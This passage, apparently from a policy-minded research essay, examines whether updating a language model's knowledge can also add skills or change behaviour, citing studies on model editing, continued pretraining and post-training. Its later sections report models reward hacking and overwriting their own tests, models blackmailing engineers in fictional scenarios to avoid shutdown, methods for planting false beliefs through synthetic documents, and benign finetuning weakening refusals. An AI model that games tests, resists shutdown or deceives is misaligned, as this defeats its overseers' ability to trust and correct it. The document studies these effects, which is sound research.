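It does this without changing the model's weights. A program checks whether a prompt contains a name from the list of edited subjects, allowing for small differences in spelling. If it does, a small extra network produces a new vector for that name, and the system swaps it in at one of the middle layers. Otherwise, the original model runs unchanged. Mathematics problems rarely mention a listed name, so the design largely explains the lack of damage on those tests.

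The edits did more damage to what the models said about the edited subjects. After 10,000 edits, answers to other questions about those subjects stayed the same only 73.7% of the time in Llama-2-7B and 50.4% in Mistral-7B. Still, this design is promising for an exemption. The extra network for Llama-2-7B takes up only 64 megabytes, and, as with a separate store for facts, an inspector could confirm that the other weights hadn't changed. The list of names would also limit when the network acts, but not what it could make the model do then.

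### When one fact changes others

When a country appoints a new finance minister, the change affects not only the answer to who holds that post, but also the answers to who will present the next budget, who sits in the cabinet, what job the previous minister has, and which office the new one holds. A developer who wants a current model needs to update all of these answers.

A survey by Hsueh, Huang and colleagues (2024), *Editing the Mind of Giants*, describes several ways to test whether an edit spreads as it should. One replaces the subject's name with a synonym. Another reverses the question, asking which office a person holds instead of who holds the office. Others, including the MQuAKE benchmark, require the model to combine the edited fact with one or more others. Edits can also spread where they shouldn't. A model edited to place the Louvre in London might mention London in unrelated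 contexts, or associate the museum with Big Ben.

ROME has particular trouble with reversed questions. It attaches the new value to the key for one subject, and a question that starts from the new minister's name produces a different key. AlphaEdit is no better with questions that follow from the edited facts. In the full run on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the edited model scored 8.6% on these questions, compared with 3.7% before any editing. The unedited model scored 46.4% when Ren and colleagues put the relevant facts in the prompt.

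Li and Goyal (2025), in *Memorization vs. Reasoning*, found much the same weakness after continual pretraining, so it may not be due only to how little of the model editing methods change. They invented updates about 1,000 real people, companies and other subjects, and had GPT-4o write five news articles about each. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on these articles and a much larger collection of real news about the same subjects.

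The models learned many of the updates. Li and Goyal's own training method precedes each article with a model-written passage about its subject, to connect the news with the model's existing knowledge. With this method, the models picked the new fact over misleading alternatives 61% and 71% of the time. When the old fact was also an option, accuracy fell to 45% and 35%.

Li and Goyal then asked 60 questions that didn't name the subject of the update. They had chosen subjects on which both models answered the direct questions correctly, but between 78% and 85% of the answers to these 60 questions relied on the old fact, and at most 3% stated the new one. For example, the articles said that the Edinburgh International Science Festival had given up all private sponsorship, but when asked which events the investment firm Baillie Gifford still sponsored, a model listed the festival first.

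The 3% slightly understates the models' accuracy, because a correct list of Baillie Gifford's events would leave out the festival, and the scoring counted such an answer as containing neither fact. Between 15% and 22% of answers contained neither fact, but about four in five of all answers were wrong however those are counted. Supplying the correct articles in the prompt raised the share of answers that used the new fact to 70%, although a quarter still used the old one. An ordinary search raised it only to 17%, probably because the question gave no name to search for.

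Both models are small and old, and Li and Goyal say that larger ones may behave differently. The results still suggest that adding a fact to a model does not ensure that it can reason from that fact. A refreshed model could pass a test of new facts and still give outdated advice.

### Which beliefs ought to change

All these tests assume that somebody knows which answers should change. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase and colleagues (2024) argue that this assumption is poorly founded. Researchers have treated editing as a case of belief revision, the philosophical problem of how to change a set of beliefs after learning something new. The paper lists twelve open problems with that approach, concerning how to define the task, how to build tests for it, and whether language models have editable beliefs at all.

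The Space Needle example shows why the definition is difficult. If an edit places the tower in Paris, perhaps workers moved it there, or perhaps it was always there. The 1962 World's Fair in Seattle had a Space Needle only if the tower was moved later. The model's beliefs must be consistent, but logic doesn't determine which ones to give up. Tests also include claims too vague to have definite consequences, such as Hase and colleagues' example that half of Americans live "paycheck to paycheck".

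The third group of problems is more basic and concerns whether an edit changes what a model believes. If a model has learned to imitate many writers who disagree, changing what it says in one context may not change anything that could properly be called its belief. An editor would then have to decide whether to change the model's representation of the world or only its representation of what certain people would say.

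One reply is to edit only facts that can really change, and to say how they changed. Li and Goyal did this by giving every update a sequence of events. They criticise an earlier dataset in which Elizabeth II, who died in 2022, marries a new husband in 2034. They also argue that an update should keep the old fact alongside the new one, since a model needs information about both past and current ministers. This answers much of the objection for a refresh, because the consequences of a real appointment have already happened and reporters have written about some of them.

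Another reply is to leave the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, as Ren and colleagues recommend for practical use. But the model must still infer what the fact implies. Neither reply settles consequences that remain uncertain, such as whether the new minister will raise taxes.

The same problem would affect a rule that allowed edits to a list of facts. If the rule forbade changes to any other answer, a good update would break it by correctly changing the model's answer about who sits in the cabinet. If the rule also allowed changes that follow from the listed edits, someone would have to decide which changes qualify. A regulator could list a few of these changes for each fact, but not all of them.

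### Losses, gains and a ban

Research on editing mostly finds that models lose skills rather than gain them. The gains are tiny. With AlphaEdit, for example, mathematics scores rose by 0.45 points after ten edits but were 0.35 points below their original level after 100. There would therefore be little reason for a ban aimed at capability gains to prohibit small numbers of factual edits. Any damage to the model would mostly harm the developer rather than the public.

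This evidence is limited because the researchers were looking for damage. In these experiments, they edited arbitrary facts, many of them false, and did not choose any edits to make a model better at something. The formulas for ROME and MEMIT accept any key and value, so a developer could in principle use them to store a useful programming pattern.

An inspector with both versions of a model could check the size of an edit more easily than its content. ROME changes a matrix by adding the product of one column and one row, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this pattern to identify the edited layer. MEMIT adds a sum of such products to a matrix, with no more products than facts. In GPT-J, any change to one of these matrices can be written as a sum of at most 4,096 products, so a batch of 10,000 facts need not leave a recognisable pattern.

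The losses also matter for a ban because developers will want to repair them. The repair would involve teaching the model a skill, as it would after the damaging updates by Atreya and colleagues, and the regulator would have to decide whether the repair had only restored the model's earlier level of skill or raised it.

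## How a refresh can bring in new skills

Editing single facts rarely makes a model more capable, but a refresh on ordinary text might, because new web pages contain explanations and working code as well as news. A model can also gain skills during post-training. Developers often repeat this step after updating the base model (the model before post-training), and they can change the examples and rewards each time.

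### AI-written pages in new crawls

Web crawls have always contained textbooks, solved problems and programs. A recent crawl adds code for new tools and a growing amount of AI-written text. An older model that trains on a newer model's output could pick up some of the newer model's abilities as well as facts.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated how much of this text there is. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 releases of Common Crawl, dating from January 2019 to August 2026, and ran programs that detect AI writing. These programs miss some AI text and wrongly flag some human text. The simplest correction for both errors is

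p = (q − e) / (s − e)

Here p is the true share of pages with AI text, q is the share the program flags, s is the chance that it flags a page with AI text, and e is the chance that it flags a page without any. If a program flags 25% of all pages, catches 85% of pages with AI text and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, the true share is 20%. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate model, in which the error rates vary with language, site type and text length. They estimated e partly from crawls made before 2022, since almost none of that text can be AI-written.

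An estimated 24% of pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from February 2023 to January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. These figures imply a share of about 11% in January 2025. The newest pages in the refresh by Öncel and colleagues dated from June 2025, so a refresh on the latest crawls would include perhaps twice as much AI-written text as theirs did, before any filtering.

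Much of the AI text on the web is unlikely to teach a model reasoning or mathematics. Nearly four-fifths of the increase in AI text came from the sites with the fewest important links to them, such as those of hair salons, other small businesses and local clubs. In August 2026, AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages in the least-linked group and 11.6% in the most-linked group. It was also less common on .edu and .gov sites than on .com sites.

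Other pages might teach a model new skills. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that some pages in the base model's web data contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek had not deliberately added synthetic text, but its model may have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models.

Filtering for quality doesn't seem to remove AI text. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) ran a detector on two filtered collections, FineWeb-Edu (which Öncel and colleagues used) and Nemotron-CC. In both, the estimated probability of AI writing was flat until the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and then rose sharply. FineWeb-Edu's average educational score hardly changed over the years, so it didn't reflect the trend.

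There is little direct evidence on how much reasoning a base model learns from AI-written pages in a crawl. ARC-Challenge scores rose after the refresh by Öncel and colleagues, and AI-written pages may have contributed, but their choice of educational pages could explain the rise on its own.

### What an educational filter selects

How developers filter web text can strongly affect a model's performance, according to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024). Öncel and colleagues count a page as educational if people could learn about a subject from it, which rules out shopping, entertainment and menu pages. A filter for educational value would tend to select a page that works through ten equations over a notice that a minister has resigned. The notice contains a new fact but doesn't teach much, while the page teaches a method, even if the mathematics is centuries old.

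Even a moderate preference for explanatory pages can change the mixture a lot. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of every 1,000 pages in a crawl explain how to do something, and that a filter keeps 30% of those and 2% of the rest. That leaves 30 explanatory pages and 18 others, so the explanatory share rises from 10% to 63%. A developer could therefore add a lot of text that teaches skills without choosing any page for that reason.

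A developer who wanted only facts could filter the other way and discard the explanations. For the imaginary library release with a renamed function, an extra input and a new order of calls, the developer might keep the release notes and the list of functions, and drop every page with worked code.

| Pages dropped | What the model would probably fail to do |
|---|---|
| Tutorials with complete programs | Use the new order of calls in a program that runs |
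| Upgrade guides showing old and new code | Convert an existing program to the new release |
| Questions and answers about error messages | Work out why a converted program crashes |
| The library's source code and tests | Allow for behaviour that the documentation omits |

The refreshed model might give the function's new name, though even that is uncertain. The small model in *In-Cell Learning* could answer hardly any direct questions after training on bare listings. A more capable programming model might do better, because it could combine the new facts with skills it already had. Strict filtering may therefore hinder knowledge updates least in the models that a ban would mainly target.

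The dropped pages would also have taught skills that aren't specific to this library. A good tutorial shows how to break a task into parts, and an answer about an error message shows how to trace a fault. A regulator might want to keep those lessons out of a refresh, but they are on the same pages as the new interface, often in the same lines of code. Release notes can teach them too, because many include short examples.

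### A large gain from a thousand examples

Any such filter would have to be very thorough, because a small amount of well-chosen text can greatly improve a skill. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a post-trained model with 32 billion weights, on 1,000 examples. Each example was a question followed by long reasoning and an answer, both written by Google's Gemini.

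The researchers began with 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science. They removed badly formatted examples and any question that the Qwen model or a smaller version of it could already answer. From the remaining 24,496, they sampled 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring those with long reasoning. The training used ordinary next-token prediction.

The table compares the result with those from other training data. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 problems from an American school competition, and MATH-500 has 500 competition problems of varying difficulty. All figures are percentages.

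| Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| 1,000 chosen at random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 chosen for quality, difficulty and variety | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

Training on the selected examples raised the number of correct AIME answers from 8 to 15, a large gain on a very small test. The improvement on MATH-500 is firmer evidence because it represents 45 more correct answers. Training on all 59,000 examples produced almost no further improvement.

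Muennighoff and colleagues then raised the AIME score to 56.7% without more training. When the model was about to stop reasoning, their program added the word "Wait", and the model kept reasoning and often corrected itself. An automated grader marked only 53.6% of the 1,000 training answers correct. The examples therefore seem to have taught the model mainly how to work through a problem, rather than facts about the subjects.

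The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 7 chip-hours, compared with 394 for the full set. Researchers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at most, so the run used no more than about 2.5 × 10¹⁹. A standard estimate for training on whole documents is

FLOP = 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

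By this estimate, refreshing Llama-3.1-8B on 6 billion tokens, as Öncel and colleagues did, takes about 2.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is more than ten times the computation of the reasoning run, even though that run used a model four times the size. A computation limit high enough to allow the refresh would also allow the reasoning run.

The examples would also make up less than 0.2% of that refresh, even at 10,000 tokens each, or 10 million in total. But Muennighoff and colleagues trained on the examples alone, and they might have much less effect if scattered among billions of tokens of web pages. A developer who wanted the full effect could train on them separately at the end.

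### Teaching a skill or bringing it out

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that so few examples were enough because the model had already learned to reason in pretraining, and the new training only activated that ability. If so, a model could score much higher after a refresh without learning any new skill.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found good evidence for this in two models. They left the weights unchanged and supplied only the first two tokens of each answer. For Olmo-3-7B, these were a full stop with two line breaks, then "Okay", and accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%. A version of the same model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, scored 75%. Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 72% to 87% when its answers began with "Alright" and a comma.

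A simple formula separates the two explanations. If x is a problem and c is one of the ways in which the model might begin its answer, then

accuracy = Σ p(c | x) · a(x, c)

Here p(c | x) is the probability that the model begins with opening c, a(x, c) is its chance of reaching the right answer from there, and the sum is over all possible openings. Training can raise accuracy by making good openings more likely, which brings out an ability the model already has. It can also make the model better at continuing from a given opening, which is closer to teaching.

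In these experiments, reinforcement learning mostly made good openings more likely. The probability of Olmo's best opening rose from 0.14 to 0.65, and that of Qwen's rose from 0.04 to 0.58. After the first two tokens, the base and trained models made similar predictions when given the same text.

Starting Olmo's answers with "Okay" worked because of the model's training data. In mid-training, the last part of pretraining, the developers had included synthetic examples of reasoning, 83% of which began with "Okay". Wang and colleagues took an earlier saved version of the model and repeated mid-training on 10 billion tokens, with every "okay" changed to "chicken". When they started this model's answers with "Chicken", it scored 37.2%. A model trained on the unedited text scored 2.4% with the same opening.

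So reasoning examples in pretraining text can determine when a model reasons, without any post-training. A refresh might have a similar effect if the new crawl contains enough AI-written reasoning with similar openings. That effect would be easy to miss, since Olmo's score nearly doubled or halved depending on two tokens.

*Inverse Knowledge Search over Verifiable Reasoning* (2025) argues, to the contrary, that long, detailed chains of reasoning were almost absent from human web text, so a base model that imitates this text has almost no capacity to produce them. If so, reinforcement learning would create a new capacity. But the paper assumes this without testing it, and a low probability of producing such reasoning doesn't prove that a model can't produce it. Qwen3-14B, for example, rarely began with its best opening but reasoned well when it did.

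The two accounts may fit different models. Olmo's developers had put reasoning examples into its training text, so they had already taught it part of the ability that a two-token opening brought out. Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, and they note that more complex post-training may add abilities that no opening could bring out. A refresh on recent crawls could therefore teach an older model a skill that a newer one already has and only needs to use.

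A rule on capability may have to treat both cases alike, because in each the model solves problems after the update that it would not normally have solved before, and its test scores rise in the same way. To prove that an ability was new, someone would have to show that no prompt could have brought it out of the old model. Failing to find such a prompt is weak evidence, because there are so many possible prompts.

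If two tokens are enough to produce a gain, banning the training that produces it would arguably achieve little. A regulator could account for this by comparing the best scores that skilled testers can get from each version. That would exclude gains users could already get, but the result would depend on how hard the testers tried with the old model.

### Repeating post-training after a refresh

Post-training can involve as much text as the refresh. One stage of DeepSeek-R1's post-training used about 800,000 examples, of which about 600,000 involved reasoning. An earlier version of the model had written the reasoning examples, and DeepSeek kept only those with correct answers. The 800,000 examples averaged 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion in total. A developer that repeated post-training with new material on this scale could easily teach the model more skills than the new web pages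 did.

Öncel and colleagues gave original and refreshed versions of OLMo2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B the same post-training, using a public dataset called Tulu 3. In the first stage, supervised training, the models learned to imitate worked examples.

The second stage was preference training, using a method called direct preference optimization. It shows the model pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. For each pair, it lowers the loss

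−log σ(β[log(p(y₁) / p₀(y₁)) − log(p(y₂) / p₀(y₂))])

Here y₁ is the better answer and y₂ is the worse one. The model's current probability for an answer is p, its probability before this stage was p₀, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model near its earlier version. The formula contains no term for whether an answer is up to date, so any effect on recent facts is a side effect.

The table shows the models' percentage accuracy on questions about events after the original cutoff. "Supervised" means after the first stage, and "both" means after preference training as well.

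| Base model | Multiple choice, supervised | Multiple choice, both | True/false, supervised | True/false, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B, original | 44 | 45 | 52 | 52 |
| OLMo2-7B, refreshed | 46 | 46 | 57 | 59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 38 | 41 | 53 | 56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refreshed at rate 0.000001 | 42 | 42 | 53 | 53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refreshed at rate 0.00001 | 47 | 48 | 55 | 54 |

Supervised training preserved at least part of the benefit of each refresh. The refreshed OLMo2-7B scored 2 and 5 points above the original on the two kinds of question, and the refreshed Llama models scored 0 to 9 points above their originals.

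Öncel and colleagues conclude that preference training helped the refreshed OLMo2-7B and slightly hurt the refreshed Llama-3.1-8B. In their table, the harm to Llama is at most 1 point, which could be noise. They also write that preference training had little effect on the original models, but it raised the original Llama's score by 3 points on both kinds of question. After preference training, the Llama version refreshed at the lower rate was 3 points behind the original on true/false questions. It had lost its earlier advantage mainly because the original improved.

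With only two base models, the experiment can't show what caused the difference. The post-trained models were also tested only on news questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether identical post-training leaves a refreshed model with the same skills as before.

A rule could require developers to reuse their old post-training data after a refresh. This would prevent them from adding new examples, but it would be harder to apply to reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on its own answers. A refreshed model would produce different answers, so it would learn from different material even if the questions and rewards stayed the same.

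### Reusing the old post-training

Another option is to skip the repeat and copy the effect of the old post-training onto the refreshed model. *Chat Vector* (2023) does this by adding a difference between two sets of weights:

θ_new = θ_refreshed + (θ_chat − θ_old)

Here θ_old is the original base model, θ_chat is that model after post-training, and θ_refreshed is the base model after further pretraining. If a weight is 0.50 in θ_old, 0.53 in θ_chat and 0.48 in θ_refreshed, its new value is 0.48 + (0.53 − 0.50) = 0.51. The calculation handles each weight separately and needs no training data.

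It is not obvious that this should work, because the post-training adjusted weights that the refresh has since changed. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) relates the weight difference Δθ to its effect on the model's predictions. For small differences,

log p(v; θ + Δθ) − log p(v; θ) ≈ Δθ · ∇log p(v; θ)

The left side is the change that post-training makes to the log-probability of a token v. The right side depends on the base model only through the gradient, which measures how that log-probability responds to each weight. If the refresh hardly changes the gradient, the old difference should have nearly the same effect on the refreshed model. This is less likely to hold after a large update or a long series of small ones.

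The method has worked between versions of the same model. According to *GIFT* (2026), two later papers used weight differences to carry abilities from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. One of them, *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing* (2025), proposes the method both for base models that a developer has trained further and for those it has retrained from scratch.

*EstLLM* (2026) used this method on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, after further pretraining to improve the model's Estonian. It multiplied the difference by a factor α, which lets a developer adjust its strength. But it added the difference to a model that had already had new supervised and preference training, so the method supplemented post-training rather than replacing it. Learning a language is a bigger change than learning a year's news, which suggests that an ordinary refresh would be easier.

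The method needs both the old base model and its post-trained version. *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024) notes that without them, a developer has to repeat all of the post-training. A company refreshing its own model would have both, but an outside group working on a public model might have only the post-trained one.

This method is attractive for an exemption because the developer adds no new lessons after the refresh, and an inspector with all four sets of weights could check the subtraction and addition exactly. But the difference can contain skills. In *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors* (2025), the difference comes from a model that has learned to reason, and adding a multiple of it gives another model some of that ability. A rule would have to require that the difference come from an earlier version of the refreshed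 model. Otherwise, a developer could use the same step to import skills from a stronger model of the same design.

A limit on computation would not prevent this. For a model with 8 billion weights, one subtraction, one multiplication and one addition per weight take 24 billion FLOP in total. That is about a billionth of the upper estimate for the *s1* training run, which was itself very small.

### OpenAI's January 2025 update to GPT-4o

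The entry for 29 January 2025 in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describes the update that moved GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024. Besides the gains in mathematics, science and programming, it lists better understanding of images and more use of emoji. It names several tests on which the model improved, including GPQA for science, MATH for mathematics, and MMMU and MathVista for images, but gives no scores.

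OpenAI linked the newer data to more current answers and better web searches. It did not explain what caused the other improvements. In March and April 2025, it announced further improvements in science and mathematics without mentioning a later cutoff, so it could probably make such improvements without newer text.

Separating the causes would require at least one more version of the model. If S(text, post-training) is the score for a given combination, the total gain is

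S(new, new) − S(old, old) = [S(new, old) − S(old, old)] + [S(new, new) − S(new, old)]

The first bracket is the gain from the newer text, and the second is the gain from changing the post-training. Calculating either one requires S(new, old), the score of a model trained on the newer text but given the old post-training. OpenAI could have built and tested such a model, but it released only the versions from before and after the whole update, so outsiders cannot tell how much each change contributed.

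## How factual text changes behaviour

OpenAI's January 2025 update also changed how often GPT-4o used emoji. This is a habit rather than a fact or a skill, and developers normally teach habits in post-training. But text that only states facts can change a model's habits too. Researchers have shown this by training models on thousands of documents written as if a claim were true, then testing how the models behave.

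### Making a model believe a claim

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, describe the method, which they developed at Anthropic:

1. Write a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true, and a matching description of the real world.
2. Ask a language model to list the kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks, and then to suggest specific documents of each kind.
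3. Have it write the documents, check them against the description and revise them.
4. Train the target model on about 40,000 of these documents with the next-token objective, as if they were more pretraining text.
5. Test whether the model now behaves as if the claim were true.

The tests include multiple-choice and open questions. The hardest one shows the model both descriptions and asks which is more likely to be true.

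The claims ranged from false news, such as twelve countries bidding to host the 2034 football World Cup, to false physics. After training, Claude 3.5 Haiku treated all but the most implausible as true. When trained on documents stating that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, it used the cube in physics problems, but it identified the square as correct when given both descriptions.

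The effect doesn't depend on AI-written text. Wang and colleagues also trained models on real news articles about events after the cutoff, which worked about as well as the same number of synthetic tokens. The original models declined about half of the open questions about recent events, often because they treated the events as later than their cutoff, but after training on synthetic documents they declined only about a fifth. A refresh is supposed to have this effect, but it shows that new facts can weaken a habit taught in post-training.

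### How deep the change goes

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether models use such claims or merely repeat them. They gave Llama-3.3-70B 24 false claims, one at a time, using documents, a persuasive prompt or AlphaEdit, the method that edits weights directly. One claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then gave the model tasks that depend on the temperature but don't mention the claim, such as writing a program for a smart oven, drafting safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimating the bakery's maintenance budget.

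Models trained on documents usually applied the false claim in these tasks. Models given the persuasive prompt also applied it, but often gave it up when another model argued against it. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. Telling the document-trained models that they had just learned something false, and should reason from first principles, barely reduced their belief. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) also found that beliefs from training on documents resisted such arguments better than beliefs supplied in a prompt, even when models had been specially trained to accept the prompt.

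Reasoning rarely undid the change. Qwen3-32B reversed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases, whereas Ren and colleagues found that a reasoning model's own reasoning led it to reject facts added by direct editing. This makes document training a better way to update a model, but it could also make a false report in a refresh hard to correct.

Slocum and colleagues measured several conditions for the effect:

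- Belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. Implausible claims needed more.
- A wider variety of documents made models better at applying a claim to indirectly related questions, even though the number of documents stayed the same.
- Citing well-known institutions as sources made little difference, so a model may not give much extra weight to a reliable publisher.
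- Larger models believed the claims as strongly as smaller ones or more so, across models with 1 to 72 billion weights.
- A low-rank update of rank 1, the smallest possible, could produce strong belief after ten passes over the documents.

The last result is another reason not to rely on low-rank updates to keep a refresh narrow.

False news from after a model's training cutoff was especially hard to detect inside the model. Slocum and colleagues taught 20 true and 20 false claims to Llama-3.1-8B, then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal vectors to tell the true claims from the false ones. It identified most of the false claims but none of those about events after the cutoff, which the model had no earlier knowledge to contradict.

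### How specific the change is

The training also affected answers to unrelated questions. Slocum and colleagues taught a model a false account of how Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, won approval in the United States. When asked for advice on a career in healthcare policy, the model mentioned Relyvrio in its answer. Its internal vectors contained traces of the topic even when it processed ordinary web text.

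Mixing in an equal number of ordinary web pages reduced these intrusions. Putting a short tag at the start of each synthetic document, without training the model to predict the tag, reduced them further. The model then learned to raise the topic mainly when it saw the tag. Neither step greatly weakened the model's belief in what the documents said. So including ordinary text in a refresh would probably stop a model from constantly mentioning the news, but the news might still affect what it does.

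Wang and colleagues found no substantial effect on the general ability of Claude 3.5 Haiku or Llama-3.3-70B in tests of reasoning, knowledge and safety. GPT-4o-mini's scores fell sharply, but the researchers attribute this to how OpenAI's service required them to train it. A test of skills alone could therefore miss a large change in what a model treats as true and how it behaves as a result.

### Documents about cheating

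The cake documents changed a model's behaviour by changing its information about cakes. Documents about AI models can affect behaviour more directly, because the model may apply the description to itself.

Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, report preliminary experiments at Anthropic on how training documents change a model's behaviour. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as changing the program that grades the answer. One set of documents described Claude as a model that always does this when it can, and a control set described it as a model that never does. The documents discussed reward hacking without giving examples of it, and both sets used words related to reward hacking about equally often.

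They trained several models on each set, making three passes over the text, and then tested them on tasks designed to elicit cheating. The table shows results for the largest model in a series and for a separate Haiku model, before any post-training.

| Measure | Model | Before | After "always" documents | After "never" documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Largest | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
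| Reward hacking | Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning about reward | Largest | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Reasoning about reward | Haiku | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

The control set helps separate the effect of the documents' claims from the effect of their topic. Rates of reward hacking moved in opposite directions after training on the two sets, whereas both should have risen if reading about reward hacking were enough to encourage it. Reasoning about reward rose after both sets, perhaps because some control documents said that following the user's wishes is the best way to earn reward. The comparison is imperfect because the "always" set was larger, at 149.9 million tokens compared with 92.3 million, and included extra claims that linked seeking reward to cheating. But most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens of training, so the difference in size probably mattered little.

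The "always" documents didn't increase reward hacking in one of the larger models, and the "never" documents didn't reduce it in the smallest, which often gave incoherent answers. The tests also counted some minor faults, such as pretentious language in a description of a painting. Serious cheating remained rare. After a little reinforcement learning to teach the answer format, the "always" version of Haiku tried to overwrite the tests of its own code in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the version without the documents.

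More extensive post-training removed most of the harm. Attempts to overwrite tests fell to zero or nearly zero, and the increase in deception disappeared, except for a small rise in deceptive reasoning after one kind of reinforcement learning. Slight increases in reward hacking remained, though some may be noise. Some versions also still flattered users more, giving political answers that matched their stated views.

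Some of the effect may have remained without showing. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues gave the models supervised training, after which all of them rarely reasoned about reward. They then trained the models on tasks that rewarded cheating. All the models cheated more, but those trained on the "always" documents reasoned about reward much more often than the others. An updated model could therefore pass a test of conduct and still respond to later training differently from one that was not updated.

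Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *Model Spec Midtraining*, using documents about a model specification, which sets out how a developer wants its model to behave. Two models with identical later training on conduct could adopt different values if their earlier training documents described different specifications. Repeating the old post-training after a knowledge refresh therefore doesn't guarantee the old behaviour.

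### What models read about AI

A refresh on web text will include new writing about AI, such as news reports, research papers and fiction, unless the developer removes it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic case study in which models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. The training data of a model with an earlier cutoff couldn't have included those results, but a refresh could add both the study and the discussion of it.

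The new text may also describe the model being trained on it. When a developer first pretrains a model, nobody has reviewed it or complained about it, but by the time of a refresh, thousands of pages may name the model and describe its faults. A rule that admitted only facts from after the cutoff would allow these pages, which resemble the documents about Claude in the reward-hacking experiment.

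In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of how text about AI affects models. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each and varied only the text about AI. One model trained on ordinary data. Another trained on data from which they had removed text about AI and about menacing non-human characters, which was 9.3% of the main pretraining text. Two more trained on ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems in these documents behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

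The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model has to design its successor and can make it either share the developers' goals or be loyal to the model's own values. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 questions. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action before post-training.

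| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so the model trained on ordinary text had only a weak preference for the good action. The documents about badly behaved AI removed that preference on matching questions but had no effect on the others. This is modest evidence that 1% of bad examples makes a model worse. There is much stronger evidence that 1% of good examples makes it better, since the improvement carried over to questions without matching documents.

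Post-training reduced the differences between the models but didn't remove them. With a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with good examples. Surprisingly, the model trained with bad examples did better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad conduct may be easier to train out of a model that was trained on text about it. Writing about dangerous AI therefore doesn't necessarily make a model dangerous, and removing it all might not be the best remedy.

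They also tried adding the documents at the end, much as a refresh would, by training a finished base model on another billion tokens, half of them synthetic documents and half replay. With good examples, the model chose the harmful action 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% when the documents had been present throughout, but it needed only about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. Before post-training, documents added later had a larger effect than documents spread through the whole run. A refresh also comes at the end, so its text may have more influence than its small size suggests.

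These results come from one training run per model and from two-choice questions, not from observing models act. The models with good examples also scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across seven general tests. A developer could therefore change a model's behaviour considerably while its measured ability stayed the same or fell slightly, and a rule that covered only gains in ability would allow this.

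### Harmless training can weaken refusals

Further training can also change a model's behaviour when the training text doesn't describe any behaviour. In post-training, developers teach models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a robbery. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Qi and colleagues that harmless further training can weaken these refusals.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, further trained eight post-trained models with 8 to 32 billion weights on five ordinary collections of instructions, programming requests, school mathematics and medical questions. In 84 of the 138 resulting versions, the share of harmful requests that the model obeyed rose by at least 10 percentage points.

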